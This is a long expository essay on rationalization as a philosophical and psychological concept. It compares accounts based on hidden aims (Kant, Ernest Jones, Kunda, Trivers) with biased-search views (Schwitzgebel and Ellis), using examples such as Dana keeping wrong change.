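# Rationalization: explanations whose aim is hidden from the person who gives them

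## What rationalization is and what it is not

People often give reasons for what they believe or do, and usually this is unremarkable. Rationalization is giving reasons for some purpose other than finding the truth, such as keeping a good opinion of oneself, without realizing it. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones introduced this critical sense of the word in 1908, though Kant had described much the same habit in the 1780s. The word is now used in psychology, moral philosophy and ordinary quarrels, not always with the same meaning.

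Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give an example in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller mistakenly gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once, and her first thought is that she got lucky and need not point it out. Then she starts finding reasons to keep the money. She tells herself that someone who can't count out change shouldn't be selling papers, that a couple of the papers she bought from him last week were wet, so she has been overpaying and this evens things up, and that nearly everybody keeps wrong change when it favours them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that if Dana had seen a stranger receive the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for the stranger to keep it.

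As a working definition, a person rationalizes when they give reasons for a belief or an action, giving those reasons serves a purpose other than truth, and they are unaware of this.

- **Someone gives reasons.** Dana gives hers only to herself, which is enough, since Schwitzgebel and Ellis count private reasoning along with public defence. A customer who pocketed the bill and thought no more about it might be dishonest, but she would not have rationalized anything.
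- **The giving serves an end other than truth.** Dana's reasons let her walk off with the money and still think of herself as a decent customer.
- **The giver does not know this.** As far as Dana can tell, she is thinking about what is fair between her and the newspaper man.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationalization requires an aim and whether the rationalizer must be unaware of it. On one view, a biased search for reasons is enough, without any further aim. On another, which D'Cruz defends in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, the rationalizer is half pretending.

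Dana acts to keep the money, and she explains her action in order to feel innocent, or to look innocent if anyone asks. She might fail to see either aim, but the definition concerns the aim of the explanation. Dana can know that she wants the twenty dollars (she has just congratulated herself on her luck) and still rationalize, because she doesn't see why wet newspapers come to mind at this moment. A hidden aim is an end that shapes a person's explanation without the person knowing it.

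A person can be unaware of the aim of her action without rationalizing. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, imagines a student who says she chose philosophy out of a love of knowledge, when she was really drawn to the subject's cultural status. If she knows this, she is insincere. If she doesn't, she may have made an honest mistake about herself, or her explanation may serve to hide her vanity from herself. Only the last case fits the definition of rationalization, though she would give the same explanation in all three.

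### Four things that resemble it

Deliberation is weighing considerations to reach a conclusion that is not yet settled. In Gascón's example, a person has two job offers, one with the better salary and one in a city he likes. He weighs the two, chooses, and later explains his choice by the consideration that decided it. Like Dana, he has a stake in the outcome, but his reasons could have led him to choose the other job. The line between deliberation and rationalization is not always sharp. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a man, Miguel, who would have leaned slightly towards some belief on the evidence alone, but is somewhat more confident than he should be because he likes the belief. They hesitate to call this full rationalization and see no clear point at which it would become so.

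Lying is not rationalization, because a liar knows that the reasons he gives serve an end other than truth. Gascón describes a voter who chose a candidate because both were born in the same city. The candidate is also the most honest and competent in the race, and the voter cites those qualities when friends ask about the vote. Gascón stipulates that the voter knows the real motive, so the case falls outside the definition. A barrister who argues for a client because that is her job is excluded for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also exclude deliberate lies, since they require a rationalizer to accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that the reasons offered support the belief. They quote Nietzsche's complaint that philosophers are "all advocates who resent that name". The resentment matters because it distinguishes these philosophers from a barrister, who accepts the name.

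Post-hoc justification, looking for support after reaching a conclusion, can be reasonable. A mathematician guesses that a theorem is true and then spends a year looking for a proof. She wants the theorem to be true, perhaps badly, but she holds the proof to the usual standard and will give up the guess if a counterexample appears. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer a less clear-cut example, in which the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader decides in advance that the study is poor and looks for the flaw, ready to infer one on rather light evidence. The reader is biased, in a sense, but has good grounds for distrusting the source. So finding reasons after reaching a conclusion cannot be what makes something a rationalization.

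Confabulation is a sincere but ungrounded account of oneself. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Gascón recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice. They tended to prefer pairs further to the right, yet they credited the knit, weave, sheerness or workmanship, and no one mentioned position. They had nothing obvious to gain from these explanations, and a plausible guess about why people usually choose stockings would produce the same answers. Perhaps they wanted to seem like discerning shoppers, which would make the case more like Dana's, but the result can be explained without that motive.

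| | Does giving the reasons serve an end other than truth? | Is the agent aware of that end? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization (Dana's change) | Yes | No |
| Deliberation (two job offers) | No | No such end |
| Lying or open advocacy (the voter, the barrister) | Yes | Yes |
| Honest post-hoc justification (the mathematician) | No | No such end |
| Confabulation with no motive (the stockings) | No | No such end, though the agent is unaware of what caused the choice |

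"Truth" in the table must include getting a decision right. Otherwise, the person with two job offers would fail the test merely for wanting a good job. Deliberation and honest post-hoc justification get the same answers in the table because they differ only in whether the conclusion comes before the reasons.

Self-deception overlaps with rationalization but is not the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description of it as acquiring and keeping a false belief, against the evidence, because of some motive or emotion. In one of the entry's examples, Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of the evidence she has seen suggests otherwise. Allison rationalizes if she argues away each bad report, but she may also deceive herself without giving any reasons, just by avoiding thinking about the reports.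 The entry also describes a long dispute over whether people deceive themselves on purpose, since a trick should not work on someone who knows they are playing it on themselves. The working definition of rationalization leaves open whether people do it on purpose, because giving reasons can serve an end that nobody consciously planned.

### Normative reasons, stated reasons and operative causes

Someone who asks "why did you do that?" can be asking for a justification or a cause, and much of the trouble with rationalization comes from answers that switch between the two. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an action. A stated reason is whatever the agent cites, to others or to herself. An operative cause is what produced the belief or action.

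For Gascón's voter, the candidate's honesty is both a normative reason and the stated reason, while the shared birthplace is the operative cause. For Dana, the most important normative reason is that the money belongs to the newspaper man, which is a reason to give the bill back. Her stated reasons are his competence, his wet papers and the general custom. The operative cause is her wish to keep the bill. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, that wish makes her favour the conclusion that she may stay silent, and it lowers the standard by which she then judges arguments for staying silent. They call such a wish a distorting factor, meaning something that makes a person favour a conclusion but is not evidence for it.

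Gascón, following the philosopher Maria Alvarez, distinguishes motivating reasons, which a person acted on, from explanatory reasons, which explain the act whether or not the person ever considered them. In an example he takes from Jonathan Dancy, a teacher gives a student a better grade than she deserves because her neat clothes have unconsciously influenced him. The neatness explains the grade, but the teacher did not count it in her favour. The position of the stockings worked in the same way. A man who says he refuses peppers for his health, when he simply dislikes the taste, has a motivating reason that he could probably find if he looked. Both men would give a wrong answer if asked why they acted, but correcting them would take different things.

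Philosophers usually identify rationalization by a gap between the stated reason for an action and its actual cause. In a 1985 definition quoted by Gascón, Robert Audi says that a rationalization offers one or more reasons for an action, represents the action as at least prima facie rational in light of them, and does not explain why the agent did it. Taken literally, this definition covers the voter who knows the truth and the shoppers who had nothing to hide, because it sets no condition on the account's purpose or on what the agent knows.

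A test that looks only for false causes may also miss some cases of rationalization. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post *What Is "Rationalization"?* (2007) describes arriving late out of lethargy and blaming the slow bus or the bad weather. Suppose the bus really was slow enough to make a punctual person late too. Then the latecomer has cited something that does explain the lateness, but he has chosen it over other causes because it removes the blame. If he does not notice himself doing so, the working definition counts this as rationalization.

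A rationalizer can also cite a good reason and reach a true conclusion. If the newspaper man really had cheated Dana of nineteen dollars the week before, she might have a fair claim to the money, and "this evens things up" might be a sound argument. But if she seized on that argument because it was welcome, and would otherwise have cited the wet newspapers instead, her reasoning process is no better than before. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that even an inveterate rationalizer will sometimes find reasons that a careful and impartial inquiry would have endorsed. *Who Is Rationalising?* (Sticker 2022) makes the corresponding point about Kant and adds that a single judgement never shows that someone is rationalizing; one has to look for a pattern.

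Refuting a person's argument therefore does not show that she rationalized, and her conclusion may be true even if she did. A rationalizer can also stop being one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe people who adopt a view out of bias, then explore the question and happen upon fully satisfactory grounds, on which the belief comes to rest. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also note that philosophers may find it convenient to believe this of themselves. Gascón recommends that critics spend less effort on motives. A critic can check whether the stated reasons are true, and whether the speaker applies them in similar cases, without knowing what moved her. Dana fails the second check because she does not apply her reasons when the extra change goes to somebody else.

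### Kant, Jones and Freud

"Rationalizing" is now a standard translation of Kant's word *Vernünfteln*. Sticker explains that the word can simply mean reasoning, but that in many of the central passages it means a defective use of reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes of "a propensity to rationalize against those strict laws of duty". He traces it to a conflict in every moral agent between the commands of duty, which come with no promise of anything in return, and the claims of needs and inclinations, which also seem reasonable.

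On Sticker's reconstruction, the corruption happens in steps. A person gives in to inclination and does something she knows is wrong. Her conscience hurts and her sense of her own worth suffers. Resolving to do better would dull the pain, but if she cannot bring herself to do that, so would an excuse, such as that the circumstances were exceptional or that it was only this once. At this stage she still knows what her duty was and only doubts that it holds without exception. Later she starts to use the excuse when working out what her duty is. One of Kant's examples is religious confession. A guilty person first treats having confessed as an excuse for the deed, and then comes to think that an institution able to wipe away sin must also have some authority over what morality requires.

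Kant's account explains why a rationalization has an aim of its own. Somebody who recognized no duties would have no use for an excuse. Sticker's book *Rationalizing* (2021) summarizes the point by saying that reason itself gives people an interest in being justified, as well as the means to seem so. Kant also expects rationalization to damage judgements about other people, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis give a modern illustration of how it could. Some time after the newsstand incident, Dana sees a man named Julio keep extra change at a café. She remembers concluding that it was all right in her own case, finds no relevant difference, and infers that it is all right in his. She draws this inference soberly, so it is not a rationalization, but its premise came from an earlier one.

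Jones gave the phenomenon its modern name in a short paper, "Rationalisation in Everyday Life", which he read to the first psychoanalytic congress at Salzburg in April 1908. The version reprinted by Jones (1913), in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, starts from Freud's claim that many mental processes have causes which the person neither knows nor suspects. When asked about such a process, some people find the question pointless, like the man who says that he walked down a certain street because he decided to. Others readily give a false explanation. Jones thought that everyone feels a need to give a connected and logical account of himself, and therefore quickly finds an explanation with "a plausible ring of rationality" for an act that might look irrational. He proposed to call explanations meant mainly for private use "evasions" and those meant for the public "rationalisations", but conceded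 that the two overlap and that one word would do for both.

Jones's example of an evasion is a man brought up among Baptists who examines the evidence for his faith with apparent impartiality and finds it overwhelming. He takes offence if anyone suggests that he believes because his father did. A man from a Catholic home hears the same arguments and rejects them with scorn. Jones took his example of the public kind from medicine, his own profession. Physicians once gave valerian for hysteria because they believed that the womb wandered about the body and that a foul smell would drive it back into place. Physicians went on prescribing it after the theory was abandoned. Teachers of neurology needed a reason to give their students, so they called the drug an "antispasmodic", and they often gave its supposed active principle in a sugar coating to disguise the taste.

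The comparison between the Baptist and the Catholic is decent evidence that upbringing changes which arguments a person finds convincing. It is weaker evidence for a hidden aim, since each man might just be judging new claims by what he already believes, as the reader of the ice cream study does. The valerian case is better evidence for a hidden aim because it includes the teachers' need to have a reason to give, although a student who later repeated the explanation in good faith would only be passing on a mistake. Neither example comes close to supporting Jones's larger claim that most of a normal person's mental processes have sources he does not suspect.

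Jones's proposed way of detecting concealment raises a further difficulty. If someone thinks the origin of a belief is too obvious to investigate, and resists the investigation, Jones takes this as good reason to suspect that the true origin is hidden from that person. In the preface to the same book, he lists "rationalisations" among the ways in which people resist psychoanalytic findings. A critic who offers reasons against the theory can therefore be treated as another example of it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being quick to assume that others are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, a convenient way to dismiss what they say.

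The term caught on anyway. In *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), Freud credited the Salzburg paper with giving psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term". The concept has long been used outside the theory it came from, and none of the three parts of the working definition requires repression or a Freudian unconscious.

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes" uses the word in a different, neutral sense, in which to rationalize an action is to explain it by the agent's own reason for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as, for him, a form of causal explanation. In this sense, a person who buys a bottle of water because she is thirsty has a rationalization for buying it, even though she is not deceiving herself or anyone else.

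## The view that rationalization serves an aim hidden from the agent

Suppose a friend reminds Dana that last week's newspapers were dry. If she had only been working out what was fair, she would now have less reason to keep the extra money and might return it. A rationalizer is more likely to find another reason to keep it, perhaps that the seller overcharges. Because people act this way when they are pursuing a goal, many writers say that a rationalization literally has an aim.

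The philosopher Ward Jones (not the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones) offers a test for such aims in *Pragmatic Believing and Its Explanation* (2004). Following Arthur Collins, he says that a system has a goal when threats to some state cause it to act in ways that preserve that state. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature nearly constant by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. A pinball also ends up in a predictable place, but it has no goal, because nothing in the machine corrects for a bad bounce. People knew that the body keeps its temperature steady long before they knew how. One can therefore recognize a goal without knowing the mechanism or supposing that anyone has the goal in mind.

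Ward Jones applies the test to a man called Smith, whose daughter is on trial. Smith believes she is innocent because believing otherwise would be too painful. Anyone who explains his belief this way expects him to explain away or reinterpret the evidence against her, or attack its source. If he gave up the belief at the first piece of evidence against her, the explanation would look wrong, and he would seem to have been trying to find out the truth all along.

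People do not defend ordinary mistakes in this way, which is the best reason to take the aim literally. But both Smith and Dana would sincerely deny having such an aim. Proponents of the view have located the aim in a hidden part of the mind, in a process guided by a wish, or in the evolutionary history of the species.

### An intention in a divided mind

The most literal answer is that Dana intends to fool herself, much as a liar intends to fool somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two paradoxes that follow. The static paradox is that a person who lies to herself seems to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, since a liar gets a victim to believe a claim that the liar believes is false. The dynamic paradox is that a plan to fool oneself should fail, because the planner knows about it. This second paradox underlies the dispute over whether people deceive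 themselves on purpose.

The dynamic paradox is the more serious one for rationalization. Dana need not hold two contradictory beliefs about the money, since she may never have let herself conclude that keeping it is wrong. But if she set out to find excuses, she would know they were excuses, so they would do little to make her feel innocent.

One solution is to spread the deception over time. In an example from the encyclopedia, an official destroys the records of his illegal dealings and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that he did so. A year later he reads the entries and sincerely believes that he is innocent. Something similar can happen without a plan. A player of an online game finds a loophole and tells her teammates not to mention it to the administrators. When they later accuse her of cheating, she is outraged, and she remembers only afterwards that she asked for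 silence. She must have suspected at the time that the administrators would object. But most rationalization can't work this way, because it often takes only seconds, as when Dana thinks of the wet newspapers while she is still standing at the newsstand.

The other solution is to divide the mind into parts. Amélie Rorty proposed relatively independent sub-agents with their own beliefs and intentions, while Donald Davidson required only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. On either view, one part of Dana can know what another does not. But the more capable the hidden part is, the less the division explains. A part that knows the truth, understands what would comfort Dana and selects a suitable excuse is itself an agent whose motives need explaining. Alfred Mele, a leading critic, calls such devices "psychological exotica".

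Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett have tried to state the view without assuming a second self. Roşu (2023) reports in *Agency After the Fact* that, on their account, a person robustly deceives herself when she has a goal of misleading herself, pursues it strategically, adapts to changing circumstances, and retains the truth or at least a serious doubt. The strategy can be unconscious. Roşu objects that people may be reading the goal into the pattern afterwards. Mental processes could be organized in a way that looks deliberate, and saying "she wanted to avoid the truth" would then help people understand that organization without identifying its cause.

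Smith's case partly answers this objection. If someone correctly predicts which belief Smith will protect as the evidence changes, they have not merely read a goal into past behavior. Still, a correct prediction doesn't show that Smith has a plan, because we can also predict that a feverish body will sweat, which it does without a plan.

José Luis Bermúdez has a better argument for intention. People deceive themselves about only some of the things they want to be true, and an intention would explain why a wish produces a false belief in one case and not in another. Mele replies that the consequences of a mistake can explain the difference. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to learn that its makers exploit farmers. As an ordinary customer, he loses little by wrongly believing that they don't, so he demands a lot of evidence before he will change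 his mind. If he worked for a fair-trade group, he could lose his credibility by making the same mistake, so he would take the evidence more seriously even though he likes the chocolate just as much. Intentionalists also have to explain why people form an intention to deceive themselves in some cases and not others, so Bermúdez's argument does not settle the matter in their favour.

### A wish that steers the search

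A process can serve an end that the person never planned to pursue. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gave the standard account of how this could work in reasoning. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. Accuracy goals lead people to use the methods they consider most appropriate, while directional goals lead them to use those they consider most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

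According to Kunda, someone with a directional goal still tries to be rational. She looks for a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion she wants only if she finds one. She searches her memory for supporting facts and rules, and sometimes combines them into a new theory. She doesn't notice that her wish biases this search, or that a different wish would have brought up different memories, perhaps enough to justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda adopts the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

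This explains how Dana can be sincere. The papers may really have been wet and the seller may really be bad at counting, so when she checks her reasons one at a time she finds nothing wrong. But she can't learn from checking them why she thought of these facts and not of the seller's claim to his own money.

Some of Kunda's evidence comes from experiments on memory. She and two colleagues, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, led some people to think extraversion is desirable and others to think introversion is. When asked to recall their own behaviour, people who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted episodes and tended to recall them first. In a second study, people led to favour introversion were also quicker to recall introverted episodes and slower to recall extraverted ones. The effect had limits. When the researchers selected extraverts and introverts beforehand,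 the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had praised.

Other findings show the same restraint. In one experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as enjoyable and exciting. Ratings of such a task started at about –0.45 on a scale from –5 to 5, and those who had praised it later rated it 1.35. They liked it more, but far less than they had claimed. Kunda thinks people can't believe whatever they want because they have to draw on the memories they already have.

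Kunda acknowledges that psychologists in the 1970s had explained earlier results of this kind without appealing to motives. Someone who considers herself successful and hears that introverts succeed has some reason to suspect that she is an introvert, and she might search her memory accordingly. The memory experiments do not clearly rule this out. Kunda's better evidence comes from later work in Festinger's tradition, where people who had acted against their attitudes changed those attitudes only if they felt aroused and could not attribute the arousal to something else. A calm inference from their own behaviour should not depend on arousal. But arousal is not itself a goal, and some writers think that a biased search does not need one.

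Kunda also declines to say what kind of state a directional goal is. Ward Jones argues that it cannot be a principle the person follows. People must be able to follow a principle knowingly, even if they usually follow it without thinking. A quiz contestant can knowingly guess in order to win, but her answer is then a guess, not a belief. Smith cannot knowingly believe in his daughter's innocence for the comfort it brings, since thinking of the belief in that way would undermine it. Ward Jones concludes that such beliefs come from a *sub-intentional* process, one that has a purpose although the person does not start it for a reason.

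If he is right, the dynamic paradox disappears, because there is no plan for Smith to keep from himself. The argument works better for beliefs than for reason-giving in general, since a barrister can knowingly produce reasons for a fee. It applies to Dana because her reasons have to convince Dana herself.

### What self-deception may have evolved to do

In his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested why natural selection would allow a tendency to fool oneself, which looks like a handicap. As the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes him, pressure to detect deception "ought, in turn, to select for a degree of self-deception". Someone who believes her own story doesn't show the signs of knowing otherwise that give liars away.

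Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that sincere deceivers avoid the mental effort of lying and may be punished less if caught. On this theory, Dana feels innocent because people who feel innocent look innocent, which would help her if the newspaper man came after her. But the truth may still be useful to her, so in Pinker's summary of Trivers, the mind keeps it "walled off" from the parts that deal with other people. The theory thus brings back a divided mind, but explains the deception by natural selection instead of an inner plotter.

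Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a different evolutionary account, which concerns reasoning in general. They argue that people evolved the ability to reason largely to persuade others and to judge whether to accept others' arguments. If so, we should expect people to search for reasons on one side only, as an advocate does. Their theory does not require the speaker to keep a stored copy of the truth, because she can argue for her side without ever having worked out what the other side would say. The theory fits Dana's readiness with excuses well enough, but it is harder to square with her arguing with nobody, unless one adds that she is preparing for a challenge that might come.

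In their book on hidden motives, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply similar thinking to social life generally. One of their examples is primate grooming, which removes parasites. Primates spend more time on it than cleanliness requires, and they mostly groom one another. Across species, grooming time correlates with group size, not with amount of fur. These facts make sense if grooming also builds alliances and the time it takes shows that the groomer is serious. Hygiene is still a real function of grooming, just as the latecomer's bus may really have been slow.

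The evidence for the theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others is mixed. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment, co-authored by von Hippel, in which people were paid to argue that a man called Mark was good or bad. They took in information about him selectively, convinced themselves and then convinced others. Trivers predicted this sequence, but the experiment can't show that it evolved to help people deceive others. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects several objections to the theory. Humans are poor at detecting lies, which weakens the supposed pressure to evolve self-deception. Some data suggest that others trust habitual self-deceivers less, and self-deceivers often deceive only themselves.

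Yong, Li and Kanazawa offer a rival evolutionary explanation in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*. They argue that people rationalize to keep a coherent picture of themselves and the world, which helps them predict events and act decisively even when the picture is inaccurate. They admit that their claim that only humans do this is speculative. Others think self-deception is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Dana's excuses would look much the same under any of these explanations.

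Even good evidence that rationalization has a function would not show that Dana has an aim. A predatory firefly of the genus *Photuris* flashes the mating signal of another species and eats the males that come. The signal's function is to deceive them, but the firefly need not have any idea what its prey will believe. Similarly, evolution might explain why humans readily find excuses without explaining what Dana's excuses did for her at the newsstand. Explaining that still requires something that operates in Dana, such as Kunda's directional goals. The two accounts are compatible.

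### Algorithmic intent

The proposed term "algorithmic intent" would let one speak of Dana's hidden intentions without deciding what mechanism underlies them. The argument for it starts with sorting. A woman alphabetizing her books and a computer running a sorting program do very different things, and only the woman looks forward to finding her books more easily. Both are still sorting, because the word refers to getting things into order by any means. An important difference is that if someone shuffles the shelf while the woman is out of the room, she will put the books back in order when she returns. Many sorting programs would continue without correcting the change, since they contain no step for checking work already done.

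The woman's persistence suggests that we should attribute intent wherever a goal predicts behaviour more briefly than an account of the mechanism does. A complete description of her brain could in principle predict where each book will end up, but nobody has such a description, and it would be immensely long. The six words "She wants the books in order" give nearly the same predictions.

Awareness is not part of the rule. A brain can work towards an outcome without producing a description of it for the person to report. "She intends it but doesn't know it" sounds contradictory if intending is a feeling that one recognizes from the inside, but not if intent is a cause that people infer from its effects.

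Two examples show which kind of failure the rule picks out. In the first, someone adds 143 and 28, forgets to carry the one, and gets 161. The mistake benefits nobody, and she will correct it as soon as someone points it out. Knowing what she wants would not help anyone predict which sums she will get wrong. The second example is a father who has resolved to talk calmly with his unruly teenage son but keeps "losing control" and making angry threats. His outbursts come just when staying calm is not getting him his way, rather than at random points in the conversation. One can therefore predict them from what he wants, and work out what he wants from when they occur. He may still be sincere when he says he lost control.

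The example is persuasive, but the timing alone doesn't prove the point. Frustration makes people angry, and "he shouts when thwarted" is as short as "he shouts to get his way". The two explanations predict different behavior if the son never gives in to threats. A father who shouts to get his way should gradually shout less and try something else, while one who shouts from frustration has no reason to stop. We would therefore need to know whether the father adjusts to what works, which is close to Ward Jones's test.

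A sceptic can object that the rule counts far too many things as intentions. Pale skin helps people in northern countries make vitamin D from weak sunlight. If a useful outcome is enough, a pale man "intends" to make vitamin D, even if he has never heard of it. If the atmosphere changed, his distant descendants might evolve a different skin colour, which would look like persistence.

The answer draws on Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means using its composition and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as having beliefs and goals and asking what a rational agent with them would do. The intentional stance is worth adopting only if it makes the prediction better or much simpler.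 Attributing wishes to the pale man's skin adds nothing to the biological explanation, so there is no intent. Knowing what the father wants, and whether he thinks he is getting it, does help to predict what he will do.

This settles the vitamin D case, but it raises the question of whether people like Smith have algorithmic intent. In his notes, Ward Jones assigns beliefs like Smith's to the design stance rather than the intentional stance. If he is right that the design stance is enough, Smith has a goal in the sense that his body has the goal of staying warm, but he has no algorithmic intent.

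How much intent a rationalizer has under the rule probably depends on how inventive the person is. A man who changes the subject whenever his drinking comes up is fairly easy to describe as a system with one protective response. Dana is harder to describe that way, because predicting which excuse she will find requires knowing what she believes about the seller, what she considers fair and which objections she expects. The prediction then depends on asking what would serve her purpose given those beliefs. This is the intentional stance, even if she never consciously chose that purpose.

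The word "intent" is still risky because most people who hear that the father intended to threaten his son will think he planned it, and defining the word earlier in the conversation may not prevent that. Adding "algorithmic" helps only while everyone remembers what the adjective rules out.

### Can anyone refute the charge?

Ernest Jones could treat a critic's reasons as one more sign of resistance, and anyone who alleges a hidden motive can easily dismiss objections in the same way. If a man protests that he believes what he is saying, his accuser can reply that the lie is unconscious. People who can make such accusations freely will probably accuse their rivals.

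The accusation can still be refuted if it makes a definite prediction. Smith's accuser must expect him to resist evidence of his daughter's guilt, and must withdraw the charge if Smith follows the evidence. The accuser can avoid refutation by changing the motive, saying that Smith wants comfort if he stands by his daughter and wants to look impartial if he gives her up. But an accuser who needs a new motive for every outcome has predicted nothing. The rule behind algorithmic intent also counts against such an accuser, because listing a separate motive for each action is no shorter than describing what Smith did.

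Unwelcome beliefs challenge this safeguard. A jealous husband may convince himself on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, though he dreads the thought. If his belief serves an aim, he must have some further motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two candidates, that the belief keeps him alert to rivals and that he would rather suspect her wrongly than look a fool. Either could be right, but a theorist who can look for another motive whenever the obvious one fails will always find one. A proposed motive is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something else about him, for instance that his suspicion will fade when he sees no rival.

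### Blame and self-discovery

If Dana has an unconscious intention to fool herself, blaming her seems straightforward, and intentionalists generally hold self-deceivers responsible. Blame is less straightforward if her mind is deeply divided. If one part of her deceives another, the part that answers for the money looks more like the victim. She could in principle discover the intention, because it is already in her mind, just as the request for silence was already in the game player's mind. But the intention works only while she is unaware of it, which makes it hard to discover.

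If a wish steers the process, the person never chose to be biased and can at most be blamed for carelessness. Mele thinks that people can often recognize and resist the influence of their desires, especially when they consider a question important. Neil Levy replies that people rarely know when their desires are influencing them or which beliefs are affected, so they can't guard against it. Levy's point has less force in Dana's case, because she knows that she wants the money and doesn't need a theory of the mind to know that this is a reason to be careful. Smith has more excuse, since few people can think calmly about a child's guilt.

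Dana could also discover the bias without introspection, by using Gascón's check of whether she applies her reasons in similar cases. Ward Jones holds that a belief cannot survive its owner's discovery that she holds it for a benefit. That may be too strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who keeps a cherished belief while freely admitting that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine it. Richard Holton calls her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. If Dana recognized her excuses as excuses and kept the money anyway, she would no longer be rationalizing, but she would find it harder to explain herself to the newspaper man.

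An evolved function makes the least difference to blame. Dana did not choose her ancestors' circumstances, and a tendency that once helped people deceive their rivals does not make her a deceiver now. It doesn't excuse her either, since people can resist many inherited tendencies. She could not discover the function by examining her own thoughts, however honestly. She would have to learn it from biology, as a fact about humans in general. She could accept Trivers's theory and still feel sure that the newspaper man owed her for the wet papers.

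## The view that a biased search is enough

Hidden aims are hard to establish, so it would be simpler to define rationalization without them. In 2007, Eric Schwitzgebel contrasted two accounts of what makes a moral conclusion a rationalization. On the *goal* account, a person rationalizes if she reasons with the goal, conscious or not, of justifying an act and concludes that it is permissible. On the *predetermination* account, which requires no such goal, she rationalizes if something other than morality ensured that her reasoning would reach that conclusion, more or less regardless of how good the reasons were.

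Setting out to justify an act often goes together with insensitivity to reasons, since someone who wants to justify an act may pay little attention to how weak her reasons are. Schwitzgebel separated the two with a pair of cases. In one, a man wonders whether it would be all right to ask a co-worker on a date. He considers the question mainly because he hopes the answer is yes, and he concludes that it is. But asking her really is permissible, and if it hadn't been, he would have concluded that it wasn't. In the other case, a man is so in love with the idea of a communist revolution that he can't think clearly about it. He sincerely wants to reject a particular revolutionary act if it is wrong, yet he would endorse it on almost any grounds.

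Schwitzgebel thought the revolutionary was the better example of rationalizing, which favours the predetermination account. A commenter disagreed, saying that the revolutionary was just reasoning badly and that a rationalizer wants to evade responsibility or hide an embarrassing motive. The man with the co-worker wants neither, so he isn't rationalizing either under a goal account with this addition. Schwitzgebel conceded that the revolutionary wasn't a great example. He had been trying to think of a better one, and said he might have to give up the idea.

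The co-worker case still shows that hoping for an answer doesn't make someone a rationalizer if he would have accepted a different one. But the predetermination account leaves out what the person does with reasons, since a man could hold an immovable opinion and never try to defend it.

### From mismatched causes to a biased search

By 2015 Schwitzgebel was working on a paper with the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and trying to persuade him to accept a new definition. It had four conditions:

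1. The person believes some claim, P.
2. She tries to justify this belief explicitly, in order to make it appear rational to herself or to others.
3. In doing so, she comes to accept one or more justifications as the rational grounds of her belief.
4. The causes of her belief are very different from those grounds.

Ellis was most worried about the fourth condition. A belief has a long history, so "the causes" could mean nearly everything that ever happened to the person, or only the one or two things that stand out. "Very different" is also vague, but Schwitzgebel used it because stated reasons usually have some causal role, and a definition that allowed them none would miss most rationalizers. For example, once Dana thinks of the wet newspapers, they help to sustain her belief that she may keep the money, and she might give up the belief if she could think of no remotely plausible reason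 for it.

One reader objected that a mathematician who looks for an argument to support a hunch, and finds a good one, could meet all four conditions. Schwitzgebel's general reply to such cases was that once a person properly accepts a justification, it becomes a new and important cause of the belief, so the fourth condition no longer holds. That seems right about the mathematician, but it requires some way of telling when an argument has really become such a cause, since Dana would also say that her reasons convince her.

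In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's 2017 account, a distorting factor first makes a person favour a conclusion, then biases both her search for justifications and her assessment of the ones she finds. A mathematician with a hunch also looks for a proof, but her hunch doesn't lower her standard for what counts as one.

Their second main example, after Dana, is Mitchell, a graduate student who has to read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. He loathes the opaque writing and thinks he detects an authoritarian tone. He doesn't fully understand the book or the scholarship on it, but he embraces the first harsh criticism he finds. He would happily swap it for another harsh criticism, but he doesn't consider more charitable readings. Mitchell is closer to the example Schwitzgebel had been looking for in 2007, because it isn't obvious what Mitchell would gain if Kant were wrong. Someone who prefers the goal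 account could still reply that disliking a man's prose is an embarrassing reason to reject his metaphysics, and that Mitchell wants a better one.

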